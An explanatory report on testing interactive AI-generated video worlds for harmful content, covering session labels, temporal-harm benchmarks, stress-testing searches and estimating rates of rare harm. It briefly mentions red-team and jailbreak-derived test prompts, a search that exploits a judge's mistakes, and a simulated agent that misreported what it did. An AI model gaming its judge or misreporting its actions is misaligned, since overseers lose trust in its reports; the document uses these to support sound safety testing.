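A judge can read a whole session only if it is short or if someone drops some of its frames first, and the dropped frames may include the one that mattered. A user's history across sessions is even larger, and collecting it means keeping records of what people do in private, which angered AI Dungeon's players.

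It seems sensible to start with the units that take the least work to judge, and to let judgments of wider units reverse either a pass or a fail. If the frame judge flags the boy's shirt, the clip should go to review, but the session shouldn't fail on that basis alone. Sexual images of children are one exception, because no wider context could make the frame acceptable.

### What goes on the label

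"Fail" doesn't tell a developer what to fix or a parent what to expect. *SafeLens* (2026), which proposes a model for screening videos, criticises existing moderation systems for often giving only a binary answer. A useful label for a session needs at least six fields. For the canteen, they might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy category | Bullying, possibly harassment of a real person |
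| Severity | Moderate, with humiliation but no injury |
| Duration | Five falls of about eight seconds each, the first at 0:35 and the last at 2:50 |
| Who caused it | The user tripped the boy and typed the laughter. The model added the spaghetti |
| Could the user avoid it? | Yes, by walking away |
| Fictional context | Realistic style, an ordinary school, no story that explains the behaviour |

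The label describes the session, and the policy determines whether the session is acceptable. A developer could then apply one rule for children and another for adults without anyone rewatching the session. If the policy changes, the old labels will still be usable.

Duration should include times as well as a total, because five short falls and one 40-second beating could otherwise look the same. Times also let a developer work out the exposure window. Automated judges don't always supply these times. In *LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for generated worlds, a Gemini model checked 500 videos for 25 kinds of visual error. It received 20 timestamped frames from each video but reported only which errors the video contained, not when they happened.

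Cause is the hardest field to fill in. A user may ask for an event, trigger it by moving, or do nothing while the model adds it unprompted. AI Dungeon banned some players over passages the game had written, and a label with this field would have shown the mistake. The judge needs the log of actions to identify the cause, and can still get it wrong. If a fight breaks out just after the user enters a bar, the user may have set it off or just arrived as it was starting. If the fight also tends to break out in copies of the session where the user stays outside, the user probably didn't cause it.

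A user can always close the app, so evaluators should judge avoidance by whether the user had any warning before the content appeared. In the bakery example, the user who turned round in the alley had no warning.

Fictional context can change the category and severity. The same five falls might be acceptable in a cartoon about a clumsy waiter, or in a lesson on bullying where a teacher steps in after the second fall. The label should record what is on screen and what the user asked for, because a user can type "this is a lesson about bullying" and then carry on as before.

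Two people should label some of the same sessions without conferring, as ESRB's raters do, and the tester should compare their labels field by field. The two labelers will probably agree on duration more often than on severity. If they can't agree on who caused an event, there is little point in training an automated judge to decide that.

### The first tests of harm over time

No benchmark uses a label like this, but researchers have studied one part of the problem, harm that no single frame shows. This work starts with *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine text-to-video models that newer ones have since replaced. Its 14 kinds of harm include familiar ones, such as gore and copyright infringement, and three that depend on time.

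In the first, sequential action risk, each frame is harmless but the action as a whole isn't. One test prompt describes a person "acting creepy" who keeps getting closer. This is much like the example of the street with the red coat, except that in that example the user does the approaching. The second, dynamic variation risk, arises when one thing turns into another, such as a man eating a burger who suddenly becomes a pig. In the third, coherent contextual risk, harmless elements become harmful once the viewer connects them, such as the two halves of a swear word shown one after the other on a billboard in Times Square.

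The benchmark has 5,151 prompts. Some came from real users, GPT-4 wrote others, and the rest came from methods for getting past a model's safeguards. Miao and colleagues used 689 of them and generated one video per prompt with each model. GPT-4o then scored how unsafe each video was from its prompt and one frame per second, and any score above 50 percent counted as unsafe. Sixty volunteers watched the full videos, and at least three judged each one.

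| Time-dependent risk | Unsafe videos per model, by human verdict | Average, human | Average, GPT-4 | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential action | 13 to 67% | 44% | 42% | 0.75 |
| Dynamic variation | 17 to 94% | 47% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Coherent contextual | 7 to 46% | 27% | 41% | 0.63 |

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users would see such videos, because the researchers chose prompts likely to produce them. No model was safest in every category. For example, Stable Video Diffusion produced no pornography, but volunteers found infringing material in 95 percent of its videos for the copyright prompts.

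Open-Sora-Plan had the lowest human-judged rate for all three time-dependent risks, probably because of its limited ability rather than its safeguards. Miao and colleagues explain that the weaker models often couldn't produce a complicated movement or a transformation, and they expect these risks to grow as models improve. A developer who tests a generated world should therefore check that the model can draw the harmless version of a scene before crediting its safeguards. For example, if the model can't show two people shaking hands, its failure to show a fight is little evidence that its safeguards work.

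Over all 14 kinds of harm, the correlation between GPT-4 and the volunteers averaged 0.775, so the judge did somewhat worse than usual on all three that depend on time. It did worst on coherent contextual risk, where it flagged more videos than the volunteers did for all nine models. Miao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 struggled to understand how linked elements become unsafe. The prompt may be part of the reason for the extra flags. GPT-4 was told to judge the frames and not the prompt, but it could still read in the prompt what the video was meant to contain. For gore, the volunteers flagged more videos than GPT-4 did for all nine models.

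A tester who borrows this method should therefore hide the user's typed requests from the judge until it has to decide who caused an event. The tester should also sample more than one frame per second. Miao and colleagues considered that rate enough because the models of the time changed their pictures slowly. In a generated world, a user can spin round in a second, and an image that stays on screen for half a second has only an even chance of appearing in the sample.

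### Newer video benchmarks

Later benchmarks have added to the list of harms. *VMDT* (2025) sorts the risks of text-to-video models into 13 categories, which include harm that emerges only when frames are seen in sequence and physical harm to the viewer, such as video that may trigger photosensitive epilepsy. Judging frames one at a time would miss dangerous flashing, because a white frame and a black frame are each harmless and the danger comes from how fast they alternate. Flashing is easier to detect than stalking, because a program can measure changes in brightness without understanding the scene.

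*SafeGen-Bench*, the source of the hugging example, has 392 picture-and-instruction pairs in ten categories and focuses on what people and objects do over time. Not every recent benchmark does this. *AssurAI* (2025), a Korean project that covers several kinds of generative AI, judged Google's Veo 2.0 on single frames and found that extremely unsafe videos were rare. It acknowledges that this method doesn't fully account for risks from changes between scenes, and calls the result a minimal proxy.

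*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) gives the clearest comparison between judging a whole clip and judging a single frame. It gives a model a separate set of instructions for each. For a clip, the model receives eight frames in order and considers the action across them. For a single frame, it must ignore any context or motion and decide whether the image is harmful by itself. It scores both from 0 to 100, and a clip counts as harmful above 50. A tester could run both judges on the same session and look for clips that fail even though every frame passes, because a frame filter would let those through.

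Eight frames are plenty for a short video. Over a one-minute session, they would be seven or eight seconds apart, which might still be enough to show the slow pursuit in the street. Over an hour, they would be more than seven minutes apart.

The whole-clip instructions also include a leading question about whether the video depicts "an unsafe action/theme that emerges only from the SEQUENCE of frames", so a judge that tends to go along with its prompt may find one. A test can check for this by pairing each harmful session with a similar harmless one. In one version of the street session, the user follows the stranger in the red coat and blocks the door. In the other, the stranger drops a glove at the bus stop, and the user picks it up, hurries after them and hands it over on the garden path. A good judge should fail the first and pass the second, although the walking, running and turning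 are the same.

All of these benchmarks test models that turn one request into one finished video. The viewer can't act while the video plays, so a judge rarely has to decide who caused an event or whether the viewer could have avoided it. Doing well on these benchmarks therefore shows that a judge can follow a short sequence, but not that it can assess how a user contributed to what happened.

### What world-model benchmarks measure

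Benchmarks for generated worlds include user actions, at least key presses or camera movements, but they test whether the world works properly, not whether its content is harmful.

| Benchmark | Length of each test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *iWorld-Bench* | About 5 seconds | Picture quality, following camera commands, memory |
| *WorldRoamBench* | 10 to 60 seconds | Following key presses, visual drift, physics, memory |
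| *LongWM-Bench* | 60 to 180 seconds | Picture quality, consistency, memory of places, physics and cause, camera control |

*iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 models on 4,900 tasks. Most tasks check whether the camera goes where it should. Two hundred test memory by sending the camera out and back and comparing each outbound frame with its counterpart on the return. The best model, HY-World 1.5, averaged 0.79 out of 1. The paper's impact statement mentions many possible consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This is stock wording for papers at this conference, so it is better evidence of the field's habits than of these researchers' attitudes.

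The out-and-back comparison works only if the model carries out every command exactly. Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorldRoamBench* that models often move too far or not far enough, so the camera may not be where the tester thinks it is. They instead build rough 3D reconstructions of the scene from before and after the turning point and compare the two. To test whether the main character stays the same, they cut that character out of each sampled frame and show a judge the cutouts in order. The judge ignores changes in lighting and viewpoint and looks for changes in identity. A safety tester could check the same way whether the red coat on the garden path belongs to the person from the bus stop.

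Their measure of visual drift would be useful for judging harm too. They score the picture quality of every three-second stretch, with a new stretch starting each second, and then compare the best with the worst:

drift = (best stretch − worst stretch) ÷ best stretch

A result of 0.05 means the worst three seconds scored 5 percent below the best. Xu and colleagues chose this method because some worlds collapse in the middle and partly recover, which a comparison of the first and last frames would miss. Harm can also disappear before the end, as in the market square where everyone went home, so a session's severity should be based on its worst stretch. Xu and colleagues also warn against comparing drift between sessions of different lengths, because a longer session has more chances to contain a bad stretch, and the same caution applies to harm.

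*LongWM-Bench* has the longest tests and covers 300 tasks and 12 models. Genie 3 could run for only 60 seconds, so it has no scores for memory or control. Lyra 2.0 and Matrix-Game 2.0 both scored about 79 out of 100 for keeping the main subject consistent from frame to frame. But when the camera left a place and came back, Lyra scored 80 for resembling the original view, and Matrix-Game 2.0 scored 25. In a world as inconsistent as Matrix-Game 2.0's, a judge can't assume that a person the user meets on returning to a place is the person who was there before.

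All 12 models were poor at continuing a process, such as ice melting or smoke drifting. The best scored 36 out of 100, and Genie 3 scored 22. A fire that should spread towards trapped people may just flicker in place, which makes the scene milder. This safety is accidental, like Open-Sora-Plan's, and will disappear as models get better.

The checklists in *LongWM-Bench* would also transfer well. They give a judge about five specific questions for each task instead of asking for a general impression. Language models drafted the questions, and people checked them, discarding roughly a fifth as vague, repetitive or impossible to verify on screen. For the street session, the questions might include "Does the user turn each time the pedestrian turns?" and "Can the pedestrian reach the door?" These are easier to answer consistently than "Is this intimidating?"

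With these checklists, the judge ranked ten models almost as the human annotators did. The agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 means identical order, compared with 0.94 between the annotators. That is high, but it measures how well the judge ranks models over 40 tasks, where mistakes on single videos can cancel out. A judge that decides whether to fail a session needs to be right about that session, so testers should measure agreement one session at a time.

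A high score on these benchmarks doesn't make a world safe. In the street session, a model would score highly while helping the user stalk a stranger if it obeyed every key press, kept the coat red, kept the street corners in the right places and treated the garden gate as solid. A safeguard that refused to let the user block the door would lower the score, because the model would have ignored a command. People are even less likely to notice this problem because, for the tests of control, Xu and colleagues preferred open fields, wide corridors and empty plazas, which have no obstacles and presumably no people to follow.

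### Is there a content-safety benchmark for generated worlds?

There doesn't appear to be a public benchmark that judges the safety of a whole session in an interactive world. The broadest list of benchmarks is in *WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a software project that brings together 270 models and 74 benchmarks. Its November 2026 catalogue describes 18 benchmarks for world models, and none of the descriptions mentions harmful content. Among the 33 for video generation, the entry for *T2VSafetyBench* mentions harmful content, and another lists "trustworthiness" among its extensions. The remaining 23 test robots and other agents that act in physical or simulated settings.

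The catalogue leaves out both *WorldRoamBench* and *LongWM-Bench*, so it could have left out a safety benchmark too. Developers may also have unpublished tests. But *LongWM-Bench* compares itself with six rival benchmarks, and the capabilities it lists for them are control, revisits, physics and continuing change. If a well-known test of harmful content in interactive worlds existed, at least one of these papers would probably mention it.

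This is partly because research on world-model safety mostly concerns robots and other agents. *Towards Safe World Models*, an October 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, does list interactive video models such as Genie, but the risk it names there is that a realistic picture may hide errors about cause and physics. Such errors matter when a robot uses the picture to plan, but much less when someone is exploring a haunted house for fun.

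Earlier reviews take a similar approach. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) looks for faults in generated scenes, which it calls pathologies, but the scenes show traffic and robot arms. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) is more relevant because it separates models that steer machines from models that produce video for people to watch, and puts Genie in the second group. Its main concerns for that group are biased depictions, tampering with training data, and misuse. Bias covers the town where nearly all the thieves have dark skin. Misuse might cover the canteen, but not the child who wanders into something frightening by accident.

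One of Parmar's measurements could still help with judging content. Parmar slightly disturbs the first observation and compares the resulting error in a model that carries its memory forward with the error in one that starts afresh each time. In one design the error was 2.26 times as large with memory, and in another it was only 0.65 times as large, so the disturbance faded. A tester could similarly insert one violent moment early in a session and measure whether the next minute becomes more violent than in a copy of the session without it. If it does, judging that moment alone would understate its severity.

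### Is doing it worse than watching it?

The field for cause matters most if acting out a harm affects people more than watching it. Australia's rating guidelines assume that it generally does. The benchmarks can't test this assumption. Miao and colleagues' volunteers watched videos that other people had requested and judged whether each was unsafe, not how it made them feel. The researchers expected watching alone to be unpleasant, so they warned the volunteers beforehand and gave them a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes.

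Research on conventional games hasn't settled the question either. Some studies of violent games report small increases in aggression and others report none. Many compare a violent game with a peaceful one, so they can't separate the effect of committing violence in the game from the effect of seeing it. Finding no increase in aggression also doesn't rule out that players felt frightened, ashamed or upset, which may matter more for a child in a generated world.

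A fairer comparison would have one person play through a session and another watch the recording, so that both see the same images. If the player is more distressed afterwards, the images can't explain the difference. However, the player knows what is coming and the viewer doesn't, so surprise could make watching more distressing than playing, especially when the model adds content unprompted.

A virtual reality headset fills the user's view and can make a character seem to stand at arm's length, so it could make a scene more upsetting even for someone who only watches. To separate the effect of closeness from the effect of control, researchers would need four groups, with players and viewers both in headsets and at ordinary screens. If only the players wore headsets, researchers couldn't tell which of the two had caused a difference.

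Even with a convincing null result, testers would need to record whether the user or the model caused an event, because the developer has to know whether to change what the user can do or what the model adds.

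## How can testers find harmful paths among too many to try?

A judge can only assess sessions that somebody has played, and even with eight possible inputs and one choice per second, there are 8^60 (about 1.5 × 10^54) ways to play a single minute. A million copies of the world running one-minute sessions nonstop for a year would play about 5 × 10^11 of them. Many sequences are nearly equivalent, since looking left and then right shows the user much the same things as looking right and then left. But even if only one sequence in a trillion trillion led somewhere new, more than 10^30 would remain.

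Choosing inputs at random is a poor way to explore, because random movements tend to cancel out. A player who takes 60 random steps forwards, backwards, left or right typically finishes about eight steps from the start, so in the generated bakery that player stays near the bread. If reaching the alley and looking back takes ten particular inputs in a row, a random player will get all ten right about once in a billion attempts.

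### Testing as a search

People who test aircraft systems, cars and games have had this problem for longer, and they treat it as a search through states, using actions to move from one to the next. In a generated world, the state is everything so far that could affect what comes next or the judge's verdict. The current frame isn't enough, since the last frame of the street session looks harmless by itself.

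The judge gives the session a harm score, which measures how close it came to breaking the policy. The player model estimates how likely a real user is to choose each action. Testers need both to find the most likely harmful session, but they can start without a player model if they only want to see as many different situations as possible.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and advises them to climb, descend or hold level. Almost any safety system fails if the other pilot behaves strangely enough, so its designers need to know which failures are most likely, not just which are possible.

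In this method, a search program chooses what happens around the system under test, such as a pilot's turn. The simulator carries out the choice and returns how likely that choice was and whether a failure has occurred. If the run ends without a failure, the simulator also returns how close it came to one. A formula turns these results into a reward, which the program uses to make better choices in later runs. In a generated world, a simulated player would replace the pilots, and the world model and its safeguards would be the system under test.

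Written for a generated world, the reward is:

after each action: log p(action | what has happened so far)

at the end: +B if the judge fails the session, −d if the judge passes it

B is a fixed bonus, and d is the miss distance, which measures how far the session was from failing. Because adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, the program gets the highest total from the harmful session whose actions, taken together, are most likely.

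Suppose a session in the bakery lasts three actions. The judge scores it from 0 to 10, where 10 is a breach, and the miss distance is 10 minus the score. B is 10.

| Path, with the probability of each action | Whole path | Sum of logs | Judge's score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admires the bread (0.9), talks to the baker (0.7), buys a loaf (0.8) | 0.504 | −0.7 | 0 | −10.7 |
| Goes out the back (0.1), climbs the wall (0.1), turns round and sees hate symbols (0.5) | 0.005 | −5.3 | 10 | 4.7 |
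| Goes out the back (0.1), climbs the wall (0.1), jumps down and sees half a symbol on a torn poster (0.5) | 0.005 | −5.3 | 4 | −11.3 |
| Admires the bread (0.9), types "the oven catches fire" (0.02), types "the doors lock" (0.1) | 0.0018 | −6.3 | 10 | 3.7 |

The alley scores higher than the fire because users are nearly three times as likely to take that path. But the torn poster gets a lower reward than buying a loaf, even though the poster is a useful clue. A program that learned from these rewards might go back to the bread just before it would have found the symbols. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that rewarding likely actions can have this effect, and that the search may then find no failure. The tester could multiply the miss distance by ten, which would give the poster a higher reward (−65.3) than the loaf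 (−100.7).

With so few paths, a tester could try them all. For longer sessions, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search. The program keeps a tree of the openings it has tried and the average reward that followed each. In most runs it follows branches with high averages, but it adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it finishes the run with random choices and updates the averages.

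The search looked for cases where two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It found one in 18 of 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters, and in 25 of 100 encounters with three aircraft. When Lee and colleagues gave random sampling the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, it found none. (The 18 percent is how often the search succeeded. Estimating how often a failure occurs takes other methods, such as importance sampling.)

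One result exposed a weakness in the design. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages about which should climb and which should descend. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this weakness, which suggests the search was finding real problems.

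Other results depended on how the simulation modelled pilots. In some, an aircraft suddenly accelerated up or down towards another as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer in reality than in their simulation, because they left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. A player model with a similar gap would lead a developer to fix the wrong paths first. And when a search finds no failure, the tester can't tell whether none exists or the search missed one.

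Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with the older system, TCAS, by running both in parallel and searching for cases where only one failed. They found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. Tidepool's developer could use the same comparison when she replaces her model, to look for paths that were harmless in the old version but are harmful in the new one.

### When the pedestrian walks into the car

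*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The search controlled one or two pedestrians and the errors in the car's sensors. It found collisions in all three scenarios, but the pedestrian was to blame in two. Only the third showed a fault in the car, which ignored people until they had stepped into the road.

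The search had worked as specified, because the researchers had counted any collision as a failure. They concluded that only collisions the car is responsible for should count. A search of a generated world could have the same problem. If any prohibited scene counts as a failure, the program may keep returning sessions in which the user typed a request for one. Those sessions are useful for testing the filter, but they would crowd out cases like the alley, where the model added the symbols unprompted. Testers should therefore search separately for harm that the user caused and harm that the model added.

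The study also compared two ways of running the search. Using a neural network to choose the actions took between 800,000 and a million simulator steps per scenario. Tree search took between 1.85 million and 1.61 billion steps, counted over 100 runs, and the paths it found were less likely to occur.

Both searches got feedback on how close the pedestrian had come to the car. A judge that scores whole sessions may give no feedback until the end. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to score each run only after it finished. Their version still found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with.

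### Return first, then explore

Game testers often care more about covering the whole map than about finding the most likely fault. One way to do this is with an algorithm called Go-Explore, which saves each new state it reaches, later picks a saved state, returns to it and explores from there. *Go-Explore* (2019) compares this to turning on the lights in one room of a house, then in the rooms next to it, until the whole house is lit. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), the algorithm solved every Atari game on which no earlier program had beaten people.

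Dividing a long path into short ones can reduce the number of attempts needed. If the program can detect progress after every two of the ten inputs that lead to the view of the alley, it needs about 64 attempts to find each pair, or 320 in total, instead of a billion. If only one attempt in ten starts from the right saved state, it needs about 3,200, which is still manageable.

*Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022) tests the algorithm on three game levels. On the smallest, it consistently found two planted bugs, one of which let the player get on top of a boundary wall and fall off the map. On the largest, a city 1.5 km across, 16 simulated players working in parallel covered the map in ten hours on one machine. Random play made little progress there, as did a curiosity-driven method, which rewards a player for seeing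 unfamiliar things. The curiosity-driven method may have struggled because it loses track of places it has already visited. Random actions ended up working better than that method when they started from a well-chosen saved position.

In that study, a position counted as new if it was more than a metre from every saved one. This wouldn't be enough for the street session, where the user can reach the same spot with or without following somebody there. The tester could instead define states by events, such as whether the user has followed one person round two corners, whether the street is empty and whether the lamps are out. These three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations, so the program could record that it had tried an empty street and a dark street, but not a pursuit through a street that was both.

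*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that automated playtesters miss later content if they explore without making progress, and keep checking the same narrow path if they progress without variation. For this reason, some developers give their testers different personas. In a generated world, one might rush ahead, another might interact with everything, and a third might try to annoy the characters.

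### Scripts that grow after each incident

Car developers also keep libraries of situations that every new version must handle. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the driverless-car company Waymo adds to its library. Staff compare conflicts from road tests with the scenarios already there. They add a set of scenarios to represent any conflict the library doesn't cover, and may add variations of those it does.

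*scenario.center* (2024) presents a database of city driving scenarios extracted from recorded traffic, all described with the same parameters, which makes it easier to see which combinations the tests have covered. An entry for a generated street could also have parameters, and three kinds of lighting, four kinds of pedestrian and five starting distances would give 60 versions. The entry should set a goal, such as staying behind the same pedestrian for two corners, and let the simulated player choose the key presses.

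*WorldMark* has 500 standard test cases, with movement commands that work across its ten models. The cases test picture quality, memory and control, but a safety tester could reuse the approach and have the judge look for harm instead.

A library is better for checking that an old problem hasn't come back than for finding new ones. *CART* (2026) tested language models both by replaying stored prompts unchanged and by letting an adaptive tester develop new ones. The adaptive tester usually produced higher failure rates and average risk scores. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM models were especially sensitive to it, while Claude was comparatively robust. A developer who relied on replay alone would therefore have underestimated the weaknesses of some models more than others.

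Replaying recorded actions and exploring freely work well together. In *GameAnything* (2026), where AI agents modify games, one evaluation replays the actions that the agent submitted with its work. In another, a separate agent first explores the game without seeing those actions. The replay can confirm that a feature works as demonstrated, but it can't show what happens when a player does something else.

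### What people still find

AI developers hire specialists, known as red teams, to try to provoke harmful output before release. These testers can think of actions that nobody listed in advance, such as asking Darth Vader for British slang. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises current exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears. In a generated world, a tester who stopped there wouldn't learn whether the scene gets worse, whether the user can leave or whether the safeguards activate late.

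*WorldAuditBench* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of human and automated testers in 3D worlds, though it concerns glitches. It planted one fault in each of 213 tasks, set in worlds built with conventional game software. Some faults were visible at once, such as a floating chair. Others appeared only after the tester acted, for example by walking into a fence that should have been solid or looking away from an object that then changed.

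About ten computer science PhD students found 83.4 percent of the faults, with up to ten minutes for each. Five leading AI models, exploring by themselves, found between 8.5 and 42.3 percent. The gap was widest for things that changed over time, where people found 78.1 percent and the best AI found 12.5 percent. The conditions weren't equal, because the AI testers could take only 40 actions. Even so, the result is a reason to worry about leaving the street with the red coat to an automated tester, since the harm there also has to be pieced together over time.

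A few weeks later, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, got better results by dividing the work. They break the chance of finding a fault into three parts:

p(find) = p(see the object) × p(trigger the fault, once seen) × p(recognise it, once triggered)

Six copies of a small, inexpensive model explored each world, and a more capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, reviewed their recordings. Together they found 55.9 percent of the faults for $0.69 per task. Gemini 4 Argon alone found about as many, but cost $3.22 per task.

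The explorers triggered 88.3 percent of the faults, so most of the missed faults were on the recordings, but the judge didn't recognise them. This suggests that a safety tester with a weak judge should improve it before paying for more simulated players.

Adding explorers also helped less than their individual results would suggest. One explorer triggered 65.7 percent of the faults on average. If every explorer had that chance of triggering each fault, independently of the others, six would together trigger 99.8 percent. They fell well short of that, presumably because some faults are hard for every copy of the same model to trigger.

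### An agent inside Genie 3

These glitch hunters worked in game engines, but agents can also act in video worlds. SIMA 2, an agent from Google DeepMind, sees only the picture on the screen and responds with key presses and mouse movements. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained it in video games and research environments, then placed it in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3. It could find its way to particular places there, although it had never trained in such a world.

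The team then let SIMA 2 practise in Genie 3. In the full version of this process, one Gemini model generates tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores each attempt from the video, on a scale of 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on these attempts. It practised in urban worlds, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and improved on nearly all the tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised.

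This setup has most of the parts a safety test would need. The tester could replace the score for finding the lollipop with a harm score, and the suggested tasks could include "keep behind the person in the red coat". SIMA Team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts, and the tester would need to calibrate the harm score in a similar way.

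However, SIMA 2 wouldn't behave like a typical user. Its score depends partly on whether it avoids unnecessary actions, while most of what a child does in a sweet shop is unnecessary. It also has a fairly short memory and struggles with long tasks, so it might lose a pedestrian whom a person could follow easily. A tester would need to retrain it to act less efficiently, or use it only to find paths and have a separate player model estimate how likely users are to take them.

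No published work appears to have used SIMA 2 or another agent to look for prohibited content in a generated world. The AI testers in the 2026 studies of 3D worlds look for broken walls and floating chairs. *Robotic Video World Models* finds that existing safety benchmarks for video models cover a limited range of harms, such as crime, hate and privacy violations.

### When the simulator is itself a generative model

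The aircraft simulator gives the same result whenever the tester repeats the same choices, but a world model uses random draws to generate each frame, so repeating the choices may not reproduce a harmful path. Computers produce these draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. Lee and colleagues used seeds to replay failures in software whose internal state they couldn't see. Their search recorded the seed for every step, and feeding the same seeds back in reproduced the whole run.

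A developer of a generated world could do the same by recording the seeds along with the prompt, the model version and the exact timing of each action. A key press that arrives one frame late can change the next picture and every picture after it. Small differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic could have the same effect. A tester using the finished app usually can't set the seed, so they have to repeat the actions many times. The problem is real even if the symbols appear in only three replays out of twenty.

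Fixing the seed makes a failure repeatable, but it also limits testing to one version of the world. A path that is harmless with one seed may be harmful with another, so the search has to vary the seeds as well as the actions.

Saving and restoring states is harder too. Lu and colleagues could store about 200,000 positions in roughly a megabyte because the game already contained the map. A saved state in Genie 3 would have to include up to a minute of frames, or about 4 gigabytes uncompressed, though the developer can probably store them more compactly. A tester who can't save states can replay the session from the beginning, but exploring five seconds beyond the 55-second mark then requires generating 60 seconds of video instead of five. Starting a new world from a copy of the last frame would be quicker, but the new world would not preserve what was behind the user.

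The collision tests scored harm by a distance that the simulator could calculate, but in a generated world the score comes from a judge. A search that maximises the score will therefore also find the judge's mistakes. For example, if the judge mistakes spaghetti sauce for blood, the simulated player may learn to throw spaghetti. Even without that effect, a judge that wrongly fails one harmless session in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms in a search of 100,000 sessions. The tester should have a different judge, or a person, check the worst sessions before anyone tries to fix the faults. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the reviewing model first proposed eleven possible faults from the six recordings, then rejected ten in its final review. The remaining fault, a windmill with its sails mounted flat on the roof, was real, and none of the explorers had reported it.

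Simulated players can also misreport what they did. Yang and colleagues checked their training sessions against the game engine's logs and found that one agent had claimed to walk through an object it had only walked past. A video world has no engine log, so the judge must check the recording and the key presses instead of relying on the player's account.

This kind of search could be much more expensive in a generated world. For each two-aircraft encounter, Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 steps, or as many as 100,000 steps in total. They could compare their search with random sampling on a laptop. If each step were one second of a generated world, testing a single starting situation would take up to about 28 hours of video, and testing 100 would take up to nearly four months. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait but cost just as much.

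With so few sessions to spend, the order of the tests matters. Yang and colleagues guided the agent that produced their training data with a rule from search theory, a field that studies how to look for hidden objects. The rule is to check next wherever this number is highest:

chance that the fault is there × chance that the check would reveal it ÷ cost of the check

Suppose Tidepool's developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a user can talk her characters into making threats. If so, a one-minute session would reveal the problem half the time, so the check scores 0.025 per minute. She also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some worlds become frightening as a child wanders through them. If so, a three-minute session would reveal the problem 30 percent of the time, so that check scores 0.02 per minute. She therefore tests the characters first. If they make no threats, the chance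 she gives that problem falls to about 2.6 percent and the check's score to 0.013, so she should spend the next three minutes wandering through a world.

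## How can a tester estimate how often users will meet harm?

Suppose Tidepool's developer searches for a week and finds 40 sessions that break her policy. She still can't tell whether one user session in a hundred will break it or one in a hundred million, because she was looking for harm and most users aren't. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice and can miss behaviour that will occur.

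What she needs is the probability that a session contains harm, under a stated player model:

p(harm) = sum over all possible sessions of p(session) × (1 if the session breaks the policy, 0 if it doesn't)

A tester can't run every possible session, so she runs a sample and counts the harmful ones. She should report the rate together with its conditions, for example "3 harmful sessions per 10,000, for adults who play version 1.2 for three minutes from a suggested prompt". She should also report a separate rate for each level of severity, because one sexual scene would barely change a combined rate that includes a thousand rude remarks.

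### No failures in 10,000 sessions

The simplest test is to let simulated players that follow the player model run 10,000 independent sessions. If none fails, the true rate may be zero, or it may be too low to show up. With a true rate of p, the chance that all 10,000 pass is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting that to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

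The 95 percent upper bound is therefore about 3 in 10,000. For other test sizes, it is about 3 divided by the number of sessions. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic in reverse to calculate that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003 percent has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

A bound of 3 in 10,000 allows up to 300 harmful sessions in a million. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million sessions without harm. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours of video, or 5.7 years of running a single copy of the world.

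The sessions also have to be independent. If the tester made them by continuing 100 saved openings 100 times each, she has tried only 100 openings. For harm that depends on the opening, the bound is closer to 3 in 100.

The bound covers only harm that the judge detects. If the judge detects only one in five harmful sessions, the bound rises from 3 to 15 in 10,000. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for AI agents that handle transactions, includes a case where the judge reported no failures. No correction can turn that zero into an estimate of the true rate, because scaling up zero still gives zero.

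### Longer sessions

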